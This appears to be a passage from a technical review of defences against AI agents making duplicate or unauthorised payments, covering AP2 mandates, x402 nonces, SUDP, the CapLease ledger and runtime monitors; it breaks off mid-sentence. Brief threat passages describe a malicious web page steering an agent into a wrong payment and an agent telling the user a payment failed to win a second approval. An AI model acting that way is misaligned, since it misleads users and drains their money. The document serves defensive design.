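An agent can do less damage with a token that is valid only for a particular payment. RFC 9396 (2023) lets a program specify in detail the permission it requests, and one of its examples includes the amount, the currency and the recipient's account. European payment rules have a similar requirement called dynamic linking, under which the code that confirms a customer's online payment must be specific to the amount and the payee.

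To check a binding, the bank compares the details in the token with those in the request and rejects any mismatch. This check uses no memory of earlier payments, so a payment that passes once will pass again each time it is repeated exactly. The bank can catch the repeat only if it keeps a record of earlier payments.

Binding also relies on the details being right when someone signs them. If a malicious web page causes an agent to prepare a payment to the wrong person and the user approves it, the token is bound to the wrong payment.

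### A verifier for agent payments

Lan and colleagues combined several of these remedies in a verifier for AP2, the payment protocol in which agents present signed mandates. The verifier sits between agents and the merchant's systems, and every request has to pass through it. It handles each request as follows, rejecting it at the first failed check:

1. Verify the signature on the mandate.
2. Subtract the mandate's timestamp from the current time, and reject the mandate if the result exceeds a limit, Δt, of 60 seconds.
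3. Compute a hash of the context in which the request arrived and compare it with the hash that the signer put in the mandate.
4. Try to add the mandate's nonce to a registry, where it will stay for Δt. If the nonce is already there, reject the request as a replay.
5. Forward the request to the merchant.

The context hash in step 3 is SHA-256(task ID ∥ agent ID ∥ merchant ID ∥ scope), where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ∥ joins the values end to end. The verifier works out these values, such as which merchant the agent is contacting, from the request itself, so a mandate for one merchant produces a mismatch at another. An implementation should mark where each value ends. Otherwise, task "12" with agent "3" would give the same hash as task "1" with agent "23".

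Step 4 has to be atomic, meaning no other request can intervene between checking for the nonce and adding it. If the verifier checks first and adds afterwards, and two workers send the same mandate at once, it could find the nonce missing both times, and the merchant would receive both requests. Lan and colleagues use a single database operation that adds the nonce only if it is absent and reports whether it succeeded, so only one request can succeed.

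This verifier stopped all the attempted attacks in the simulation, where signature and expiry checks alone stopped none. The size of the gap is not very informative, because that baseline lacked the nonce and context checks by design. The result does show that the verifier worked as intended when many requests arrived at once, and it did not reject any valid requests.

A more informative experiment tested the two checks separately:

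| Checks used | Same mandate sent again in the same context | Mandate redirected to another context |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Nonce check added | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Context check added | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Both checks added | Stopped | Stopped |

The nonce check does not stop redirection because the redirected mandate may be the first copy to arrive, with its nonce still unused. A system therefore needs both checks, which supports Lan and colleagues' case for combining them.

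The checks are also fast. At 10,000 transactions a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average. In a separate breakdown, checking the signature took about 2.5 milliseconds, which any verifier would have to spend anyway, while the nonce registry took 1.0 and the context 0.2. At the lowest load, the three figures are exactly 2.500, 1.000 and 0.200, so they may be delays built into the simulation rather than measurements. The conclusion is still plausible, since a modern database can look up one nonce quickly.

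Lan and colleagues report that the registry levelled off at about 12 megabytes, even when it kept nonces for 300 seconds. But each test lasted only ten seconds, so at 10,000 nonces per second the registry never held more than 100,000, or about 120 bytes per nonce. With steady traffic at that rate, a 60-second registry would hold 600,000 nonces and need about 72 megabytes. If mandates stayed valid for an hour, it would need about 4.3 gigabytes. A payment company could provide that much memory, but the amount needed grows with the lifetime of a mandate, which is a good reason to keep lifetimes short.

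### When the verifier forgets too early

The algorithm has a gap if a mandate has a future timestamp. Step 2 rejects mandates that are too old but doesn't check whether they are too new. Step 4 keeps the nonce for 60 seconds from its first use, whatever the mandate's timestamp.

Suppose the computer that signs Bob's mandate has a clock that runs 30 seconds fast, and the agent presents the mandate immediately:

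| Seconds after first use | Is the mandate still valid? | Is the nonce in the registry? | Result of presenting it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | Yes | Yes | Rejected |
| 60 to 90 | Yes | No | Accepted |
| After 90 | No | No longer matters | Rejected |

Bob can therefore receive a second $500 during a 30-second interval, even though the mandate has a valid signature, the right context and a single-use nonce. A mandate dated an hour ahead could be accepted about 60 times, because it could go through again each time the registry deleted its nonce.

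A thief could not cause this by changing the date, because that would invalidate the signature. But a fast clock could cause it by accident, and so could an agent that signs its own mandates and chooses the date. Lan and colleagues discuss clock differences mainly because they might cause a valid mandate to be rejected, and suggest synchronising the clocks or allowing a tolerance of five seconds.

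To fix this, the verifier should reject mandates dated further ahead than the tolerance and keep each nonce until its mandate can no longer pass, instead of for a fixed time after first use. For Bob's mandate, that means 90 seconds. After a crash, the verifier should follow the Kerberos rule and refuse requests until any mandate whose record it may have lost has expired. Lan and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the database never loses a nonce or holds conflicting records of one. A database that copies its entries to a backup with a delay may not meet that condition when the backup takes over.

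### What AP2 now requires

Lan and colleagues studied the first version of AP2, which Google published in 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, adds defences against replay and support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes closed mandates, which authorise one specific purchase, from open mandates, which set conditions such as a maximum price. A user who is present approves the closed mandate on a screen that no language model controls. When the user is away, the agent signs a closed mandate with its own key and presents it with the open mandate that the user approved earlier.

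AP2 now specifies the binding in detail. The merchant signs the contents of the checkout, and the mandates for the merchant and the payment side each include a hash of that signed checkout. An open mandate names the agent's public key, so a thief can't use the mandate without the matching private key. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 is designed to work with, requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's full checkout response, including the merchant's signature.

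The rules on single use are less direct. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists single use among the security requirements for version 0.2. Verifiers must reject a replayed closed mandate, and each mandate may authorise only one payment. The sample closed mandates in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* do contain a nonce. But the specification's steps for the merchant, which are to process the chain of signatures, compare the checkout hash and evaluate the user's conditions, do not mention a record of used nonces. For processing the signatures, they refer to a separate draft called Delegate SD-JWT. An expiry time is optional in a closed mandate, so a verifier that relied on nonces alone might have to keep some of them forever.

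The checkout hash may also make a mandate single-use. A merchant that marks a checkout as paid can refuse any later mandate for that checkout without keeping a separate list of nonces. This protection fails if the agent starts a new checkout for the same goods, because the new checkout has a different hash.

AP2 addresses that case under the heading "Double Spend", and gives most of the responsibility to the shopping agent. The agent must not sign a second closed mandate under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. The language model must not be able to alter these receipts, and the documentation suggests having ordinary code check each mandate before signing it. Payment companies are allowed but not required to reject overlapping mandates. So if the agent's software fails to enforce the limit, a merchant or bank that follows the rules can still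 receive two valid closed mandates under one open mandate.

Aviv and colleagues still include mandate replay among their 48 threats in version 0.2. They score it 6.3 out of 10 when one agent reuses a mandate and 6.7 when several agents use it at the same time, both in the medium range. They give 7.2 to an attack that manipulates the agent before anyone signs. The scores assume no defences and combine the researchers' ratings of several factors, so they are not estimates of how often replay happens. No complete public deployment of AP2 was available to test, so the researchers built their own.

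### Payment nonces in x402

Coinbase introduced the x402 protocol in 2025 and named it after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". A website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent's wallet signs a payment authorisation, often for USDC, a digital currency that tracks the US dollar. The check for a used nonce happens together with the payment.

For USDC on Ethereum-type blockchains, the authorisation usually includes the payer, the recipient, the amount, the earliest and latest times of payment, and a random 32-byte nonce. USDC's program on the blockchain checks the signature and the times, and checks that this payer has not used the nonce before. If these checks pass, it marks the nonce as used and moves the money in the same transaction, so neither change can happen without the other.

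This is stronger than Lan and colleagues' design in two respects. Their verifier marks the nonce as used before the merchant receives the request, so a crash between the two steps invalidates the mandate without a payment being made. Their registry also deletes a nonce after 60 seconds, whereas the blockchain's record is permanent, so even a mandate dated in the future cannot be replayed. However, the blockchain has to store every nonce indefinitely.

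The nonce prevents a second transfer of money, but the website also has to avoid delivering twice. If it hands over a file after verifying the signature but before submitting the payment, an agent could present the same authorisation twice and get two files for one payment. The website can prevent this by waiting for the payment to go through before delivering, or by keeping its own list of used nonces until it does.

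The agent can also pay twice by signing two payments. Wallet software normally chooses a new random nonce for each payment. If the agent loses the website's reply and starts again, it signs a second payment with a different nonce, and the blockchain makes both transfers.

### A grant for one operation

Yu and colleagues go further and keep the reusable credential away from the agent altogether. In their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, or SUDP, a separate program called the custodian holds the password or key that the bank accepts. The agent can only propose an operation, and the user approves that operation instead of handing over access. For Bob's $500, the protocol works like this:

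1. The agent sends the custodian a description of the payment. It includes the action and its details, an expiry time and a "multiplicity", the number of times the custodian may carry it out.
2. The custodian creates a random value, r, that will work once and expire within minutes.
3. The user's device displays the payment. If the user approves, the device signs a hash that combines r with a hash of the description. It also produces a key that the custodian needs to unlock the bank credential.
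4. The custodian receives this signed grant and immediately marks r as used. It then checks the expiry time and the signature.
5. If the checks pass, the custodian unlocks the credential, makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

If the agent changes the amount to $5,000 after the user has approved, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. If someone sends the grant again, the custodian rejects it because r is already used. The custodian marks r as used even when a later check fails, so nobody can keep trying variations with the same value. The disadvantage is that the user has to approve again after a harmless failure.

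The multiplicity field is close to what this reference calls a budget. A value of 1 suits a payment, while a user might allow unlimited use for reading an inbox. In either case, r works only once, because it protects the delivery of the grant, while the multiplicity sets how many times the custodian may use the grant.

Yu and colleagues prove that the design has six of the seven security properties they define, assuming standard cryptography works. The seventh, keeping secrets safe from someone who can read the custodian's memory, requires special hardware. They also report that the protocol adds less than a millisecond to each call, not counting the time a person takes to read and approve.

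The proof relies on two conditions outside the cryptography: the user's device must show the whole operation accurately, and the operation that reaches the bank must follow exactly from the approved description. Both sides must also write the description in the same standard form, and different payments must never produce the same text, or a signature for one would be valid for another.

### A new token passes every check

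All these countermeasures detect tokens or messages that are reused, presented by the wrong party, or presented for the wrong purpose. In the double payment to Bob, the second token has none of these faults.

| Check | The second token |
|---|---|
| Signature | Valid, because the real issuer signed it |
| Nonce | New, so it is not in the registry |
| Timestamp | A few seconds old |
| Sequence number | The next one in order |
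| Proof of possession | Valid, because the same agent holds the key |
| Binding | Correct amount, recipient, agent and task |

Neither stricter binding nor a larger registry would help, because the second payment matches the approval in every detail and its nonce is new.

TLS 1.3, which protects most web traffic, has the same limit. It lets a returning client send data before the server has contributed a fresh value. RFC 8446 (2018) explains how servers can reject copies of that data. It also describes an attack in which the client never receives the first reply and resends its request over a new, valid connection. The standard states that TLS cannot prevent this duplication and that the application must handle it.

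The objection is much weaker if the issuer asks the user before creating another single-use token, as SUDP does and as AP2 does when the user is present. The user would at least see a second request to pay Bob. But the agent may say that the first payment failed, and a user who can't see the bank's records may well approve. The issuer also can't ask a user who has left the agent to work alone, the case for which AP2 added open mandates.

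The other answer is to make the nonce depend on the approval. If two tokens came from the same click on "approve", the issuer would give them the same nonce, and the bank would refuse the second one. This would stop the double payment, but the issuer would need to keep a lasting record of each approval and match every new request to the right one. The issuer would then be tracking uses of the approval, and the token would only pass that information to the bank.

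## Counting uses of the user's decision instead of the token

When the user approves Bob's $500 payment, she doesn't know how many tokens the runtime will need to make it, and the number shouldn't matter to her. On this view, the payment should count as a use of her decision, whichever token the agent presents. The issuer records the decision and deducts a use when the agent starts to pay. Once no uses remain, the issuer grants no further permission, even if the agent asks for a new token.

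An issuer that tracks only tokens cannot count uses of the user's decision, because it has no record of that decision. Xu and colleagues conclude that the issuer must store the approved action, the act of approving it and the number of uses left. A verifier can delete a nonce when its mandate expires, but the issuer must keep this record for as long as anyone could still request a token under the decision, even after all existing tokens have expired.

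*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that an idempotency key stops a service from applying one request twice, but two requests with different keys can still draw on the same permission. To prevent this, something also has to ensure that both requests carry the same key.

The idea of permission that runs out is older than AI agents. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites a 2007 design for "consumable credentials", which become unavailable everywhere once someone uses them.

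### What identifies an authorisation

Xu and colleagues built a system called CapLease to count uses of decisions. It defines an authorisation instance, α, as

α = (σ, e_u, b)

- σ is the action identity. It covers the user, the operation, the complete arguments and the target resource. In Bob's case, these are the user who approved, a transfer, $500 to Bob, and the account concerned.
- e_u is the confirmation event, meaning one particular click on "approve". It has an identifier that stays the same if the click's message arrives twice.
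- b is the budget, which is 1 here.

The confirmation event distinguishes a mistaken repeat from a second payment the user wants. If she owes Bob another $500 next week and approves it, σ is the same but e_u is new, so CapLease creates a second authorisation. The definition also includes σ, so nobody can use her click for a different payment. CapLease hashes the operation and arguments in a standard form, so differently worded requests for the same payment should match.

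The definition leaves out the agent that makes the payment and the session it runs in. CapLease stores these in a separate "execution context", along with the task and the versions of the policy and the tool description. CapLease still checks this context, so a stranger who obtains Bob's authorisation can't use it, but changing the agent or session doesn't create a new authorisation.

If the session were part of the identity, an agent that crashed and resumed under a new session number would appear to have a fresh authorisation, and the bank could pay Bob again. The same would happen if the main agent passed the job to a second agent. The idempotency keys of Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues have this weakness because they include the agent's identity.

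### The $500 payment, step by step

Before CapLease counts anything, a separate program called the Authority Gate decides whether the payment fits the user's task and the organisation's policy. If it does, the payment goes through four steps:

1. **Issue.** The issuer checks that the user's click covers this action and budget. It then looks in the authorisation ledger for a record with the same σ and e_u. If there is none, it creates one with a single slot in the state Issued. If there is one, it returns that record. The database allows only one record per action and confirmation, so two simultaneous requests can't create two. The runtime receives a manifest, a tamper-proof copy of the record's details.
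2. **Prepare.** The runtime asks to use the slot. The ledger changes the slot from Issued to Prepared with a compare-and-swap, an atomic operation that changes a value only if it still equals the expected old value. If two workers ask at once, one finds Issued and succeeds, while the other finds Prepared and fails. The ledger then allots an idempotency key, k = H(ν ∥ j ∥ tool), where H is a hash function, ν identifies the record and j is the number of the slot.
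3. **Call.** The runtime sends the transfer to the bank with k.
4. **Commit.** The bank returns a receipt that contains k. The ledger checks the receipt and changes the slot to Committed.

The key k does not depend on the wording of the request, the time or the agent that sends it. Every retry carries the same k, and the model doesn't have to remember the key.

The ledger marks the slot as Prepared before the call because it usually can't update its own database and the bank's in one atomic operation. If it marked the slot only after the call, a crash just after the transfer would leave the ledger with no record of the payment.

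Now suppose the bank pays Bob and its acknowledgement is lost. The slot is still Prepared, and the agent asks for permission to pay again. CapLease finds the existing record at the Issue step and creates nothing new. What happens next depends on how far the first attempt got:

| Slot when the agent asks again | What the system does | Total paid to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Issued: nobody has sent a request | Lets one worker prepare the slot and pay | $500 |
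| Prepared: the outcome is unknown | Resends the request with the same k, and the bank returns its earlier result, or pays if the first request never arrived | $500 |
| Committed: the bank has confirmed | Refuses, because no slot is left | $500 |

The middle row requires a bank that recognises repeated keys.

Recovery after a crash works the same way. The restarted runtime finds the Prepared slot in the ledger and resends the request with the existing key. Restoring the agent from a checkpoint doesn't roll back the ledger, so the dishonest Bob could not get another $500 by crashing the agent.

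CapLease would not prevent a duplicate payment if the runtime asked the user to approve the payment again and she did, because her second approval would be a new confirmation event with its own budget.

### Budgets above one

A user might allow three payments of $500 to Bob, one for each month of a job. CapLease then creates three slots under one record, each with its own key, and Bob can never receive more than $1,500.

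A larger budget gives less protection against repeats within that limit. Suppose the first payment is committed and the agent then forgets it. When the agent asks to pay Bob again, two slots are still available, so he may receive the second month's money on the same day. Nothing in the ledger distinguishes this request from the intended second payment. Making the month part of the action would solve the problem, because each payment would then have its own authorisation with a budget of one.

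Counting uses is also insufficient when the amounts aren't known in advance. Zhu and Wang's design tracks quantities such as cents and paid calls to a service. Before an agent buys something, it must reserve the most that the purchase could cost. Once an authenticated receipt arrives, any unused amount becomes available again. The design can't guarantee the limit unless someone can guarantee a maximum price.

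### Cancelling an approval

In CapLease, a user who changes her mind after approving can revoke a slot while it is still Issued. Revocation and preparation both change the same ledger, so one always comes first. If revocation comes first, the agent can't pay. Xu and colleagues ran 28,200 races between the two operations, half with CapLease and half with a simpler version described below, and found no failures.

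Keeping both in one ledger matters because an approval can become invalid just after a program checks it. Santos-Grueiro tested LangChain's software for human approval with five language models. In 28 cases, the approval became invalid before the agent's change went through, and the software applied the change every time. A version that checked the approval as part of the change refused all 28. In a related experiment, checking again shortly before the change was not enough, because revocations could still arrive between the check and the change.

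In CapLease, revocation can't stop a request once its slot is Prepared. If the first request never reached the bank, recovery will send it again, even if the user has tried to cancel in the meantime. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a rule under which revocation blocks the retry instead. This honors the cancellation, but nobody learns whether the original request succeeded, so the system has to keep treating that use as possibly spent.

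Checking that an approval is still valid doesn't count its uses, so an approval that nobody has revoked passes the check a second time. Santos-Grueiro notes that applications needing single use must also make the approval consumable.

### Sharing a budget between agents

Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that has permission to buy one item and asks two other agents to shop for it, allowing each to buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but together they can buy two items.

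CapLease prevents this by taking the second agent's allowance out of the main agent's. If the main agent delegates Bob's payment, it can't make the payment itself or delegate it to anyone else. It can give the second agent narrower permission or an earlier expiry, but it can't change the action or use a different confirmation.

Other agent systems handle shared limits in different ways:

- *Concordat* (2026) also removes a delegated allowance from the parent's budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent less than zero. The next version fixed this.
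- *AIP* (2026) puts a spending limit in each token but doesn't add up what agents spend. Two tokens with limits of 50 cents could together allow a dollar of spending unless the runtime keeps its own total.
- *Bounded Agents* (2026) requires a delegated budget to be no larger than the parent's. That rule alone would let two agents each receive the full amount. The system's approval tokens also carry a number of remaining uses, which falls atomically.

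Agents can overspend even a correctly divided budget if an agent's share goes back to the common budget too early. In Zhu and Wang's example, a user allows two paid actions, and workers A and B receive one each. B uses its share. A sends a payment but gets no reply, so the program in charge assumes that A has failed and returns its share to the common budget. B spends that too. Then A's payment goes through, so the workers have made three payments when the user allowed two.

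CapLease avoids this by never freeing a Prepared slot just because time has passed. The disadvantage is that a use may stay locked for a long time when nobody can find out what happened.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Xu and colleagues state a proposition about three numbers. N_issue is the number of slots made available for an authorisation, N_admit is the number that agents have started to use, and N_effect is the number of resulting effects. The proposition first assumes that:

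- the system gives calls with the same effect the same identity, and calls with different effects different identities;
- the trusted information it uses, such as descriptions of tools, is correct;
- each confirmation keeps one identifier, however often its message arrives;
- the ledger is durable, never returns to an earlier state and is linearisable, meaning that simultaneous operations have the same result as if they had happened one after another;
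- nobody can forge the identity of a user or agent, or alter a manifest.

Under these conditions, CapLease never issues or admits more than b uses. If the receiving service also applies each idempotency key only once, there are never more than b effects:

N_effect ≤ N_admit ≤ N_issue ≤ b

Issued slots don't exceed b because the ledger keeps one record per action and confirmation, each record has b slots, and asking again returns the same record. Admissions don't exceed issued slots because each slot can go from Issued to Prepared only once, and no operation moves it back. Effects don't exceed admissions because every request for a slot has the same key, and the bank acts on each key only once. With b = 1, Bob can receive at most one payment.

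The conditions matter because if one click arrived under two identifiers, Bob could receive $1,000 without any record showing an excess. A similar overpayment could occur if someone restored the ledger from a backup made before the approval. The agent's next request would then create a new record. If that record had a new identifier, the key would also be new, and the bank would have no reason to treat the payment as a repeat.

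Zhu and Wang also require that the agent have no other way to reach the bank, a condition any such system needs in practice. An agent that also holds the user's banking password can pay Bob without going through the ledger.

### Comparison with other defences

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with four published systems. Progent checks tool calls against rules about what an agent may do. PACT checks the origin of each argument in a call, and AIRGuard checks authority just before an action. The fourth is SUDP, the custodian protocol from Yu and colleagues.

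The test used 282 workflows. Each included an unauthorised first action, a change to the details after approval, a request for a new token under a used approval, and a second use of the same token. The table shows how often each system failed to stop them:

| System | Unauthorised first action | Changed details | New token for a used approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
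| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Counting without an authority check | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results in the last two columns follow almost directly from the designs. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard were built to decide whether an action is permissible and don't count repeats, so they allow a second payment to Bob just as they allow the first. Adding CapLease to each of them would have been a more useful comparison, since the version of CapLease with no failures also used an authority check, and counting alone let through every unauthorised first action.

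The 100% result for SUDP needs more caution because Xu and colleagues let SUDP produce a new grant from the same approval, whereas Yu and colleagues designed it to require a separate approval for each grant. The result therefore applies to SUDP placed behind a system that reuses one approval. It doesn't show that SUDP would pay Bob twice without asking the user.

### Larger budgets, crashes and speed

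A second set of tests covered 7,896 cases with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10. CapLease never exceeded a budget, and it let agents use the full budget in all 1,128 legitimate cases.

Xu and colleagues then killed and restarted the software at twelve points in the process, over 12,000 test runs. They found no duplicate effects when the receiving service recognised repeated keys, but duplicates appeared when it didn't, as the proposition implies. These tests are good evidence that the prototype implements the protocol correctly. They are weaker evidence about failures that its designers didn't think of, because the same people wrote the protocol and chose the twelve points.

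The issue, prepare and commit steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, and 95% of runs took no more than 1.41 milliseconds. With eight workers, the system handled 4,650 operations per second.

A complete system can be much slower. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a system that also keeps a lasting record of each approval and repeats its checks at several points before a request leaves. An unoptimised prototype increased the median time for an action from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds. A single operation on its database took only about 0.6 milliseconds, so counting itself adds little delay. Most of the delay comes from the checks around it and from saving each step to disk.

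### Why an ordinary database did equally well

Xu and colleagues also built a simpler version called Server Ledger. It has the same records and steps, but the agent's runtime receives only a reference to the record instead of a manifest, and has the server check each operation.

Server Ledger had no failures in any column of the comparison above, and it matched CapLease in the tests of simultaneous use, delegation, revocation and crashes. The manifest therefore adds no protection against replay. A CapLease manifest can't show whether someone has already used the slot, so the runtime has to check the ledger in either version.

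A company could therefore get the same protection without adopting a new kind of token. It needs a database table that permits only one row for each combination of action and confirmation, and an update that succeeds only if the slot is still unused. Most commercial databases support both. The manifest may still be convenient when separate teams or companies run parts of the system, since each can read what the user approved without access to the ledger.

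This conclusion is more credible because it comes from Xu and colleagues themselves, who could have left out the simpler version if they had wanted only to promote CapLease.

### What refusals cost the agent

An agent that meets a refusal may give up or try something else. Xu and colleagues measured how often agents could still finish safely in 100 tasks that included an attack:

| Response to a blocked action | Tasks completed safely |
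|---|---|
| Without structured feedback | 9% |
| Structured feedback | 37% |
| Feedback with the reason used to guide a new plan | 55% |

In Bob's case, a bare refusal might lead the agent to try a card payment. A message that the first payment is awaiting confirmation gives it a reason to wait or check. Even with the best feedback, 45 of the 100 tasks were not finished. Counting didn't cause all of these failures, because the tasks were under attack and the authority check could also block actions. In a separate set of tests, all 97 harmless cases succeeded.

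Santos-Grueiro's experiments suggest that capable models recover well if there is a permitted way forward. In 20 runs with four of the models, the agent looked up the current state after a refusal. These runs ended with 19 authorised changes and no unauthorised ones.

Tong and colleagues found a larger drop in completed tasks when approvals were very strict. They tested 48 harmless tasks with a system that required each call to match its approval exactly and allowed each approved call only once. With this protection, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 tasks instead of 41, and Qwen3 Max completed 25 instead of 42. Of the 38 failures that occurred only with the protection, 33 involved arguments that didn't match the approval, and just one involved an approval the agent had already used.

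A later run points to the budget as well. Tong and colleagues loosened the match and then raised the limit from one call to three:

| Type of approval | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, one use | 12 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| Looser match, one use | 14 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Looser match, three uses | 22 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

None of the 864 attack runs in this experiment caused an unsafe effect. The models' answers varied between runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. Many harmless tasks call the same tool several times, and a budget of one suits a payment better than a calendar search.

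### Relying on one central record

Every use of an authorisation must go through the ledger, so a ledger failure stops all new payments. The ledger can also become a bottleneck. In Tong and colleagues' database test, the slowest 1% of operations took at least 0.7 milliseconds with one program writing and about 105 milliseconds with eight.

Copying the ledger to several places doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a network failure separates two data centres while both list Bob's payment as unused. If each allows the payment, Bob receives $1,000. Zhu and Wang prove that keeping a shared use available on both sides of such a break always carries this risk.

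Their solution is to divide the budget beforehand. With 20 permitted uses, each data centre could hold ten and continue working alone, although one might run out while the other still had some left. A budget of one can't be divided, so only one location can approve Bob's payment. This can delay the payment, which is usually acceptable because a late $500 is easier to put right than an extra $500 in someone else's account.

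### Support from other researchers

The detailed results for CapLease come from one preprint, whose authors designed the system, the attacks and the tests. Zhou and Zhang's survey of access control for agents also supports keeping a durable record. It concludes that a valid credential can't show whether an action is still authorised, because another agent may have used up the limit or an earlier attempt may have succeeded. It recommends reserving a use atomically and keeping the same identifier for every retry, which are the two central steps in CapLease.

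Zhu and Wang, and Tong and colleagues, each name CapLease as the closest earlier work of its kind. Both groups extend it, so they have a reason to stress what it lacks. Zhu and Wang add budgets that agents can divide and use during network failures. Tong and colleagues address the case where a payment has to restart under a new key, but the old and new keys must count as one use.

Tong and colleagues also tested AID-Guard with Stripe, in a mode that moves no real money. In 210 trials, Stripe created exactly one payment record whenever the test called for a payment, and none when a request tried to bypass authentication. The trials didn't test CapLease, but they show that a major payment service can support a design in which one approval leads to one payment.

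## Stating safety invariants for an agent's actions

CapLease keeps the number of payments within an approval's budget if its conditions hold. A third approach is to start from such a guarantee. The designer first writes down exactly what must never happen, then chooses tokens, ledgers and monitors on that basis. The budget rule is defined only in terms of approvals and payments, so it still applies after a developer changes the model or rewrites its instructions.

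A program can check a precise rule against the record of a run. Sometimes a person or a program can also prove that a system never breaks the rule. Testing can rarely show this. If two workers each take ten steps, the steps can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a double payment might occur in only a few of them. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, made this argument about ordinary programs in which several processes run at once. He expected any such program without a proof to contain subtle errors that would cause occasional, mysterious failures.

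However, a proof is only as useful as the rule it concerns. Even a rule that sounds clear, such as "one payment per approval", can be written as a formula in several ways, and some of them block legitimate payments or let duplicates through.

### Safety and liveness

Lamport distinguished safety properties, which require that something never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something does happen. He later described them as what a program is allowed to do and what it must eventually do. For example, "Bob never gets a second $500 for one approval" is a safety property, and "Bob eventually gets his $500" is a liveness property.

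Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the precise definitions that researchers still use. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set.

The definitions apply equally well to a trace of an agent's approvals, calls and results. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also includes the state of the agent's tools in the trace, and counts an agent as compliant only if the trace obeys the rules at every step.

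Let P be the set of traces that a rule allows, σ a complete trace, and σᵢ its first i entries. P is a safety property if the following holds for every σ outside P:

there is an i such that, for every continuation ρ, the trace σᵢρ is also outside P

A trace that breaks the rule does so at an identifiable point i, and nothing later can undo the violation. In the six-entry history of Bob's double payment, i is 6.

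P is a liveness property if the following holds for every finite trace π:

there is a continuation ρ such that πρ is in P

No finite record can show that "Bob eventually gets his $500" has failed, because the agent could still pay him tomorrow, however long it has already waited.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the bank pays Bob exactly once" combines "at most once" with "at least once". Separating the two helps because they need different proofs. To prove "at most once", it is enough to show that no step breaks the limit, while proving "at least once" requires showing that the system keeps getting closer to paying and cannot go on forever without doing so.

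### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor can check what the agent has done and what it is about to do, but not what it will do after that or what it would have done if an email had read differently. Because of this limit, a monitor that watches a program and halts it just before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties, as Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies*.

A halting monitor can enforce a rule only if the trace so far determines whether each step is acceptable. The rule "the agent sends a receipt after every payment" doesn't meet this condition. When the agent is about to pay Bob, the trace doesn't show whether a receipt will follow, and the agent might crash before sending one. A monitor that allows the payment may therefore let the agent break the rule, while one that blocks it also stops agents that would have sent the receipt.

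Limits on the use of an approval make permission depend on earlier actions. Basin and colleagues (2012) give this kind of policy, called history-based access control, as an example of one that Schneider's monitors can enforce.

Halting the whole agent seems harsh when a monitor could block one payment and report the reason to the agent. Schneider concluded that letting a monitor notify the program as well as halt it doesn't change which rules the monitor can enforce. A monitor that can also take actions itself, such as sending a missing receipt, can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties.

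His analysis implies that several monitors running together enforce all of their rules at once, so a designer does not need to combine the rules into one large formula. It also implies that a stricter monitor enforces any weaker rule, though it may block payments that the weaker rule would allow.

### Building the single-use rule

Suppose each entry in a trace names only the action, x, which here is "$500 to Bob". The entry approve(x) records the user's approval and pay(x) records a payment by the bank. The obvious first attempt is that every payment has an earlier approval:

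if entry i is pay(x), then some entry j < i is approve(x)

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use rules of this form for five kinds of risky action, including payments and deletions. They write them in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, which monitoring programs such as MonPoly can check directly. In that notation, the payment rule is

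□ ∀x. (pay(x) → ◆ approve(x))

where □ means "at every point in the trace", ∀x means "for every action x", → means "only if", and ◆ means "at some earlier point".

This rule catches an agent that pays without approval, but it doesn't prevent replay. The trace *approve, pay, pay* satisfies it because the single approval comes before both payments, and the formula doesn't require a separate approval for each one.

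The second attempt requires an approval with no other payment since:

if entry i is pay(x), then some entry j < i is approve(x), and no entry between j and i is pay(x)

Now *approve, pay, pay* fails at the second payment, but so does *approve, approve, pay, pay*. The user may have approved two invoices from Bob before the agent paid either. When the agent tries to pay the second invoice, the monitor blocks a payment the user wanted, because the first payment came after both approvals.

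Comparing totals avoids this. The rule could require that, at every point in the trace, payments so far do not outnumber approvals. This would allow two payments after two approvals and still block *approve, pay, pay*.

Comparing total payments with total approvals fails when the user cancels an approval. Suppose the user approves a payment to Bob, cancels that approval, and then approves a new payment to him. The total number of approvals is two, so the agent could pay Bob twice under the new approval. Subtracting cancelled approvals is not enough, because the program would also need to know whether the agent had used an approval before the user cancelled it. To track that, it would have to keep a separate count for each approval.

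The rule that works therefore counts per authorisation. Each approval entry names an authorisation, α, as in CapLease, and each payment entry names the authorisation that it uses. Two quantities describe the first n entries of a trace:

- used(α, n) is the number of payments under α among them.
- allowed(α, n) is the budget b if they include the approval of α, and 0 if they don't.

The rule is that, for every authorisation α and every n,

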